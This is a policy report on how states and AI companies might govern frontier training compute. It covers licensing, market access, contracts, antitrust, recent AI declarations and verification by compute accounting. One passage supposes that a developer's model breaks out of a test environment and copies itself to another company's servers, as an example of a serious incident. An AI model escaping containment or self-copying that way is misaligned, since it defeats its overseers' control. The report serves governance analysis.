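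The association had only 10 member governments in early 2026, up from 3 in 2017, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Customers may matter more, as ICoCA claims on its *Certification* page that clients in all sectors now require its certificate. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser want governments to do the same by making membership a condition of licences and public contracts. A firm could still refuse to join, but it would lose business. They warn, however, that many states have underfunded licensing systems with low standards and rarely check whether companies respect the terms.

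### A licence from the home state

Switzerland has taken roughly this course. When the security company Aegis set up an office there, no federal rules covered firms working in conflict zones. The debate over its arrival helped bring about a federal act, according to an interview in FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. The act requires the Swiss-based firms it covers to sign the code of conduct, which is voluntary elsewhere.

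A treaty can require its members to pass laws that bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges each party to pass criminal laws that apply to everyone on its territory and to its citizens abroad. Each party must also declare private chemical plants that handle listed substances above set quantities, and international inspectors can visit some of them. National law requires the plants' owners to keep records and let the inspectors in.

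A compute treaty could work the same way. Each member would forbid unlicensed runs above the limit, and its licences would set out how the developer counts FLOP, when it reports and which sites it opens to inspectors. A regulator can revise these conditions faster than states can amend a treaty, and can suspend the licence of a company that ignores them.

A home state could also make supervision optional and reward companies that accept it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. In return, the law would protect those developers from claims for damages when customers misuse their models. Security firms are instead rewarded by clients who prefer certified companies. The legal protection is worth most in a country where courts might otherwise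 award large damages.

All of this depends on the home state, and Norland has refused the limit. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international duty to regulate AI development because it may threaten human survival. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. On that view, Norland would have to regulate Tarn even without joining the treaty. But they accept that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires, and a duty this general would not specify how many FLOP Norland should allow.

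### Market access and the EU AI Act

States can also reach a foreign company by setting conditions for selling to their residents. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative there.

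The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 30,000 chips that would take about three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would pass this threshold in under ten days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new law.

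Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

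Meta remains subject to the Act. A company that signs the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, whereas one that declines must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. If Tarn had a turnover of €40 billion, its largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion, even if only a small part of that turnover came from Europe.

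The Act still does not limit how much compute a developer can use for training; passing 10²⁵ FLOP only triggers duties. It does not cover models that providers develop or use solely for military purposes, and it largely does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Tarn could train a very large model in Norland, use it only for its own research and never sell it in Europe. It could also leave the European market, though that would be costly. If the ten members copied this approach, its effect on Tarn would depend more on how much Tarn earned from their customers than on their share of the world's data centres.

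### A contract that a court will enforce

A company can sign a binding contract even where states have made only political commitments. The World Health Organization's 2011 framework on pandemic influenza, which does not bind states as a treaty would, works partly through such contracts. Vaccine makers want samples of new flu viruses from the organisation's network of laboratories. In return for access, a manufacturer signs a contract to share some of its output in a pandemic. GlaxoSmithKline signed the first in 2012 and agreed to set aside 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so it is not known whether a manufacturer would deliver while its own government was demanding every dose.

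After the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, more than 200 clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions on safety in Bangladeshi factories, with binding arbitration for disputes. The unions brought two cases under it, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle the second. At the satellite organisation Intelsat, telecommunications companies could sign an operating agreement alongside the states' treaty.

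In the invented case, the members could offer Tarn a contract if they controlled something it wanted, such as the newest chips. Under it, Tarn would report its large runs and admit inspectors, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitral awards, so the members could pursue Tarn's assets in many countries. But Norland could pass a law forbidding Tarn to hand over data about its computing sites. Tarn would then have to break either the contract or its home state's law.

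### Should companies have a seat?

The case for giving companies a seat starts with their control over frontier AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that private firms largely decide what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. International texts rarely apply to them directly. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman doesn't propose a seat for companies, and he stresses that states still have strong powers over markets and chips. But an international body would have to ask the companies to find out what their next training runs would look like.

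Companies also notice technical changes before governments do. Ball observes that officials designed many thresholds before reasoning models appeared, so the thresholds failed to capture these models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Tarn's engineers could have warned the ten members early.

They could also have advised them to leave that extra training out of the count. A small change to these technical-looking measurement rules could double the size of the run Tarn may carry out. *Certifying Private Security Companies* cites an earlier case in which companies steered ISO 14001, an environmental standard, towards management procedures and away from environmental targets. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition, a technology they sell. Chesterman adds that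 technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

Keeping companies out would not end their influence, because they can lobby their home governments in private. The Kimberley Process offers a reasonable compromise, in which companies lend experts to working groups and governments make the decisions. For compute, the members would also need some experts who don't work for Tarn, and they could publish Tarn's proposals so that rivals and academics can challenge them. Giving Tarn a vote is much harder to justify, because under voting rules like the security association's, Tarn and a few allies could stop the members from lowering a threshold even if every government wanted to lower it.

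### When competitors promise to slow down

Tarn can decide on its own to train as slowly as it likes, but it may break competition law if it agrees with its rivals that none of them will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2030. Customers could get weaker products and wait longer for them because the companies had stopped competing. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists those that limit "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

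A good motive is not enough to justify an agreement that restricts competition. EU law exempts such an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A slowdown might qualify on safety grounds, but the companies would have to prove that it met these conditions, and the size of the risk they had avoided would be hard to measure. In the United States, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

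A non-binding promise between companies can still break antitrust law, because European courts have treated "gentlemen's agreements" as agreements since 1970. The risk is lower when each company promises only to maintain its own safety controls, as in the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord of September 2026, or reports its plans separately to a government. Ball argues that even sharing safety research directly between developers could breach antitrust law, and that a government or private body should therefore act as intermediary.

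A state mandate reduces a company's risk under competition law because the law, rather than an agreement among competitors, imposes the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the ban on anti-competitive agreements does not apply when national law requires the conduct and leaves companies no room to compete. Companies remain responsible if the law merely encourages the conduct. A member's licence that capped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore protect a developer well, but a minister's praise for a voluntary pause would protect it very little.

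A treaty can help before states have passed laws to implement it. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts some agreements whose only aim is to comply with sufficiently precise rules in a binding international treaty. The passage concerns sustainability, so it may not apply to compute. Even if it does, a vague or non-binding text would not qualify.

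Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence purposes and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement that restricts competition less could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

One country's mandate may not protect a company from lawsuits in another. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, the makers argued that Chinese law had required it. They won on that ground, but only in 2021, sixteen years after the case began. In the invented case, Norland's letter of participation requires nothing of Tarn, so it offers no such defence. If Tarn wants to slow down together with its rivals, it has a good reason to ask Norland for a law that requires it to.

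## What have states and companies signed on AI so far?

No government appears to have joined an international limit on training compute. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have instead signed a series of political commitments on testing, incident reports, corporate oversight and supply chains. The one treaty on AI binds the states that ratify it but largely leaves out training. Who signed each text and who did not gives some idea of who might join an agreement on compute, and in what role.

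### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 government leaders, AI executives, researchers and campaigners, some in Paris and others by video link. The meeting followed talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The November meeting produced a short text on the risks of the most advanced models. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

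Whichever title one prefers, the text is a political commitment. Global News calls it non-binding, and Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes a political declaration without sanctions or compulsory deadlines. The list of signatories points the same way, since companies ordinarily can't be parties to a treaty. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives the first signatories as the Canadian government announced them:

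- Six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

Not all ten companies develop frontier AI. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have trained. OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the text's coverage of the most capable systems.

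Only two of the companies, Cohere and Mistral AI, are headquartered in a state that signed. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the other four come from Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. The six governments therefore have no home-state authority over the most important developers.

### Who came to Paris and did not sign?

The leaders of eight other countries took part in Macron's meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026). Five of them signed, but the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD also joined the call. The French list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, although the EU makes many of the AI rules for three of the six signatory states.

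BetaKit reported the day after the announcement that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. In a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced, Macron claimed to have secured commitments from everyone on three priorities. People at the meeting may well have agreed with the priorities, but several of the governments present did not sign the text.

Reports conflict on whether Japan endorsed the text. Global News listed it among the first governments to do so, but Anadolu Ajansı and dpa-AFX did not list it. According to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Japan declined to join. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said on 10 November that the government was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach. Global News was probably mistaken, since Kihara was describing his own government's position.

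Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told the meeting that she shared the goal of safe frontier AI but that countries could reach it in several ways, including through different forms of oversight. She promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, voluntary principles and a code of conduct that Japan launched through the G7 in 2023. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Both governments want to cooperate on testing, so their absence from the list is only weak evidence that they object to the commitments themselves.

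They could still sign, because the text remains open. Macron used the same format in 2018 for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which both states and companies also joined. The United States did not join until 2021, under a different president. It did not need the Senate's consent, which a treaty usually requires.

### What did the signatories promise?

ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, gives a fairly full account of the three commitments:

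- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. They will build on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The tests will concentrate on loss of control and on malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
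- Everyone involved will accept responsibilities that fit their role. Developers will publish what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they know of. They will help qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, create ways to interrupt them and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
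- Signatories will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks.

Much of this is a promise to build something later. Suppose Tarn had signed, and one of its models then broke out of a test environment and copied itself to another company's servers. Tarn would have promised to help improve the warning system, but the signatories have yet to agree on what counts as a serious incident, who should hear about it first and how long Tarn may wait to report it. Until they do, Tarn could tell one friendly government after a month and argue that it had kept its word. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the text is low on obligation, precision and delegation.

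The signatories also promised to create ways to interrupt a model. According to Diario Huarpe, however, they did not give any international authority the power to order a model stopped, and did not settle how to halt a system that runs on many servers at once. The developer would decide when to use its own off switch. Developers also keep control of oversight for now, and the newspaper describes a continuing dispute about independent evaluation. Researchers want deep, unrestricted access to the models, while companies argue that too much openness would expose vulnerabilities or sensitive data.

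### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks so. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that voluntary standards had failed before and these would too unless governments appointed regulators to follow up on them.

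As critics say, no one can enforce the text. But a treaty with the same signatories was never possible, and the governments that stayed away would have found a binding text harder to accept. It is fairer to compare the text with national law, which Martin-Bariteau wants. The six governments could write the commitments into their own licensing or procurement rules without waiting for anyone else, though this would do little about a model that an American developer uses only at home.

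Outsiders can check some of the promises without an enforcement body. Anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists, which developers have put results in it and whether the formats allow a comparison. Incident reports are harder to check, because if a developer conceals an incident, outsiders won't know that a report is missing. The whistleblower channels would help if governments opened them and employees trusted them.

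As reported, none of the commitments concerns training compute. A standard format for test results would be a convenient place to record it. If every entry gave the model's training FLOP, governments would have a public baseline for negotiating a threshold. The signatories have left the formats for later, so they could add a field for training compute without renegotiating the text.

### The San Francisco Declaration

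Six days after the Paris meeting, a different group of ten governments signed a declaration on the supply chains that produce AI chips and data centres. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They signed at a meeting of the founders of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of silicon, other minerals and the technologies made from them.

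The ten governments set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, and declared that protecting them is a shared endeavour. They also resolved to create working groups. The five proposed groups would deal with:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in key sectors;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security;
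- the security and resilience of AI.

The State Department's summary uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, which has been the US government's official name for AI since President Trump signed an order renaming it. It describes a "common understanding" and a resolution to set up groups. This is the language of a political commitment, and nothing in the summary suggests a legal duty. No companies signed.

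At signing, no state belonged to both the Paris and the San Francisco groups. Japan and Britain attended in Paris without signing, then signed in San Francisco within the week. This doesn't prove that governments had to choose between the two groups. The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco text the following week, which would put the Netherlands in both groups. The Daily Jagran also counts 24 signatories to an older, separate Pax Silica Declaration with a wider membership, so being in Pax Silica doesn't mean a state has signed the San Francisco text.

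The declaration deals with compute more directly than the Paris Call does, because its main purpose is to protect the supply of chips. The governments want that supply to be reliable for themselves and their partners, which would tend to give their developers more compute rather than limit it.

A compute agreement might still use this work. A shared list of sensitive chip technologies could do for compute what the annex does for the missile regime. The group also includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, which together account for much of chip design, chipmaking equipment and memory production, so it could withhold more from a state that refuses a limit than the six Paris signatories could. At the signing it lacked two of the most important suppliers: the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of the leading chips.

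The United States released a chip rule on the same day, 15 November. A national rule binds the companies it covers regardless of what their governments have signed, so it is likely to matter more than the declaration to a foreign buyer of American chips. But it would give the other nine signatories little assurance, because the United States can change it without asking them.

### The White House Accord

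Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, but both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The following week he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

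The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit noted, though Trump called it "morally binding". Only one government took part, so it is not an international agreement. In the invented case, it would be a promise from Tarn to Norland. The ten members could read the promise but not rely on it, and Norland could release Tarn from it at any time.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, signed both the accord and the Paris Call, so they have made public promises to their home government and to foreign ones. Both sets of promises cover internal oversight and outside examination of the companies' work. The Paris evaluators are supposed to share results internationally, but auditors under the accord would work under an arrangement between the company and Washington, so a foreign government would have to ask to see an audit.

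Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI accelerators, has signed, but the reported promises cover how companies govern themselves, not how many chips they sell or use. An auditor could check the size of a developer's training runs if the contract allowed it, but there is no agreed limit to compare it with.

### The channel between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. In a statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence", but China said only that it valued the American use of the term.

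A disagreement over a name is harmless, but the two governments could misunderstand each other over an incident channel as easily as they did over China's missile promises. If an American company's AI agents broke into a bank in Shanghai, both governments would probably call that an incident. They might disagree about whether it was an incident if a model proved unexpectedly good at such break-ins during a test in California but harmed nobody.

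The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in a binding agreement in 1971. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit the number of weapons, so both sides could sign it without giving any up. A channel for reporting AI incidents could become equally precise without restricting training.

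The next exchange was due by November, so the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November was a natural occasion for the two sides to define the channel. Companies have no announced role in it, although they would usually be the first to know of an incident. The channel's main attraction for a compute agreement is that it includes both of the countries that lead in AI, which neither the Paris Call nor the San Francisco Declaration does.

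### Earlier promises

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. Companies made their own promises six months later in Seoul.

Leaders of the G7 and Singapore met by video at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 with the United Nations, the OECD and companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to a statement by the Prime Minister of Canada. The leaders endorsed one text and the companies another. The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, initially had 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Google, Meta and Zhipu AI had therefore accepted the kind of commitment in 2024 that none of them had signed in Paris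 by 10 November 2026.

The Seoul text was more demanding than the Paris Call in one respect. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, judged whether it had crossed them, and could revise its framework.

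Companies could use compute within such a framework to decide when to run tests. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, for example, required new tests after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms. A developer that passed the tests could keep training, so there was no fixed limit on compute.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with passages on jobs and energy use. The text in CNW (2025) lists China among the signatories, but not the United States or Britain. The United States had signed at Bletchley and endorsed the leaders' text in Seoul, so its absence from later texts reflects a change of policy more than a fixed objection to signing anything on AI. China's signature in Paris suggests that it will join some broad texts even when the United States does not.

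### A treaty that binds states

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has produced a binding treaty on AI. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States outside Europe that helped draft it may also join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

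Members must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the convention to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each state either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fulfil the convention's purpose. The state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

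This clause helped states with very different views on regulation agree on one text. It also means that two companies doing the same work in different countries may face very different requirements under the treaty. If the ten members copied the clause for compute, one could pass a law against oversized runs while another issued guidance to developers and declared that appropriate. Both would be full members, but the second state's binding duty would place no firm limit on its companies.

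The convention would not cover most training runs in any case. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Members must assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but that provision does not cover the compute used to train a system.

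The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. No state had ratified it when Canada and Japan signed. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official list of ratifications.

### The United Nations and the G20

Some governments want an international body with more authority. On 22 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 20 countries, including Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). They urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

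The statement goes beyond the Paris Call by raising verification by an international institution, but signing it does not commit any of these governments to accept verification. Canada, Finland and Norway signed both texts. The statement's thresholds are based on what systems can do rather than on FLOP. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

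The United States also held the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, and scheduled its summit in Miami for December 2026. Innovation ministers met on 1 and 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to prepare for it. According to Jiji Press's *AI開発規制を抑制=G20イノベーション相会議* (2026), they agreed that new regulation should focus on problems that existing frameworks can't handle. A separate document on AI called on governments to limit new rules to filling gaps and to encourage private investment.

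A supporter of compute limits could argue that training is such a gap, since no international rule covers it. The host probably would not have welcomed that argument in Miami, given the ministers' emphasis on investment and Trump's speech three weeks later. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Libnanews reports that Burnham wants AI at the forefront of its discussions. Because the G20 works by consensus, Britain could put compute on the agenda but could not get a limit adopted over American or Chinese opposition.

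### Does any of these texts limit training compute?

None of them does, and neither does the EU AI Act. The table lists each text's signatories at launch unless it gives a later date.

| Instrument | Who signed or agreed | Main promise | Legally binding? | Connection with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu AI | Publish safety frameworks; stop if risks become intolerable | No | None required; a company may use compute to time its tests |
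| Framework Convention on AI (opened September 2024) | The United States, Britain, the EU and others; Canada and Japan in 2025 | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | None; mostly excludes research and development |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Exchange information on AI incidents and hold a dialogue | No binding text announced | None announced |
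| UN joint statement (September 2026) | 20 states, including Canada and Germany | Explore an institution for standards and verification | No | None; refers to capability thresholds |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | No | None reported, though Nvidia signed |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | Common evaluations, developer responsibility, early warnings | No | None reported |
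| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Ten states, including the United States, Japan and Britain | Protect AI supply chains together | Apparently not | Protects the supply of chips |

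## Which parts of a compute limit can be left voluntary?

A treaty could state a compute limit in one sentence, such as "no party shall permit a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP". To make that sentence work, governments and companies would have to carry out six tasks:

- define the threshold, including how to count FLOP and which chips the rule covers;
- count those chips and record where they are;
- declare data centres and large training runs;
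- check the declarations;
- stop a forbidden run;
- control exports of chips.

As a non-binding participant, Norland could help with definitions, counting, declarations and checks, because each piece of information it supplies is useful even if others are missing. A ban on large training runs is different, because a single developer that ignores it can build the system everyone else agreed not to build. The usefulness of Norland's help would depend on what inspectors can find out and how fast.

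### A run that takes 29 days

Suppose Tarn has 100,000 chips in one data centre in Norland. Each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that researchers often use as a unit of measure. The time needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An inspector who wants to predict when Tarn will reach the limit needs to know how many chips are working on the run, how fast they actually work, when they started and how much compute had already gone into the model. Speed is the hardest to establish, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If Tarn's engineers got 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second out of each chip, the run would pass the limit after 23 days.

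At this pace, a reporting deadline that sounds strict can be useless. If Norland promised to report a run within 30 days of its start, Tarn could finish the run the day before the report was due. With weekly reports, the inspector might hear of the run on day 7, when Tarn has used 24 percent of the permitted compute. If Tarn then takes three days to answer questions and an inspection takes a week, Tarn will have used 59 percent by day 17, and governments will have 12 days left to decide what to do.

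With 300,000 chips, the run would take less than ten days, and the same procedure would finish about a week after the run ended. Tarn would therefore have to declare a large run before starting it. The inspector would also need to know beforehand which data centres are big enough for such a run.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking compute much as an auditor checks a company's books. Their study is a RAND working paper that has not been through peer review, and it draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The owner of a large group of chips declares what it has and what it used the chips for. Inspectors then try to confirm four things:

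- the declared work took place as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large undeclared groups of chips.

A violator would choose whichever check is easiest to defeat, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

To confirm that known data centres did nothing else of importance, inspectors would use what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They compare the chip-hours available (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour) with the chip-hours that the declared work must have taken:

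chip-hours accounted for = FLOP in the verified work ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × efficiency)

Over a 90-day quarter, Tarn's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 69 million of them. Suppose Tarn declares 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of permitted work, made up of smaller runs and answers to customers' queries. If inspectors confirm all of it, they have accounted for 139 million chip-hours. The remaining 77 million would be enough for a forbidden run, so Tarn still has to account for more. Once it has accounted for 150 million, the remaining 66 million are too few for such a run.

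Owners with more chips have to account for a larger share of their chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, Tarn has to account for about 68 percent. With a million, a forbidden run would take up only 3 percent of the quarter's total, so Tarn would have to account for 97 percent. Baker and colleagues expect measurements taken from outside the chips to have significant margins of error, so the method is least convincing for a developer that holds most of the world's compute.

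Efficiency is the main source of error. It ranges from below 1 percent of a chip's peak to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the software, so inspectors can't calculate FLOP from electricity use alone. They have to assume that the operator is efficient, because underestimating its efficiency would allow it more chip-hours than the work took. An honest but inefficient operator will then have hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such an operator improve its software, which would also lower its electricity bill.

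Verification could also expose a developer's secrets. To confirm that declared work took place, inspectors would repeat random parts of it, which requires access to the developer's code, data and model, its most valuable assets. The proposed solution is a small "trusted cluster" of chips that the inspectors supply and guard, in a building where the developer controls everything that leaves. The cluster would report little more than whether the declared work complied.

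### What is ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence and believe that each could eventually cover all four checks by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

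Governments could start with human sources, which need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's first Gemini paper lists 1,254, so a large secret project would normally involve many people who might reveal it. But nobody knows how well human sources would work against a state that picks a small, loyal team, and teams could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

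The technical sources need years of work. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Sensors can be added to existing chips, but accurate readings might require one per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

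Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough estimates for individual verification methods, assuming strong political support and a well-funded state as the opponent. The table shows some of their ratings. A method they expected to take less than a year may not be available now, because somebody still has to do the work.

| Method | What it would help to establish | Feasibility | Time needed |
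|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Who holds the chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Whether the register is correct | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances and exits | Whether anyone has moved chips | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that show their location through the timing of signals | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
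| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Whether the groups can train one large model together | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Whether enough chip-hours remain for a forbidden run | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether the work took place as described | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors fitted beside the chips | What the chips are doing | Medium | 2–5 years |
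| Cutting the power | Whether the chips are off | High | Under 1 year |

The estimate for compute accounting looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart noted that the argument about leftover chip-hours was still difficult to make and pointed to Baker's forthcoming work for progress on it. That work has since outlined three ways to do the accounting with sensors and listed unsolved problems for each. A government could probably use a rough version to supervise a company that mostly obeys the law sooner than it could use one to catch a hostile state, which is much harder.

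Limiting the connections between chips is one of the more promising near-term options. Developers could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. This setup could run a text chatbot but would be too slow for the usual way of training a large model, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without reading any code. The limits might be too tight for some permitted uses, such as generating video.

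Scher and Thiergart also stress that access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to walk through a data centre and read its code can learn what the data centre is doing without special chips. If Norland wants to take part soon, it will have to let foreigners see more than it would need to once better tools exist.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and ask which of the proposed methods would still work as dangerous systems need less compute. They divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips outside them.

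They judge that known methods are technically sufficient for the monitored data centres, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut. They conclude the same about new chips, since so few companies make them that governments could track production or, at worst, halt it. Finding hidden chips, however, becomes unmanageable as the sites holding them get smaller.

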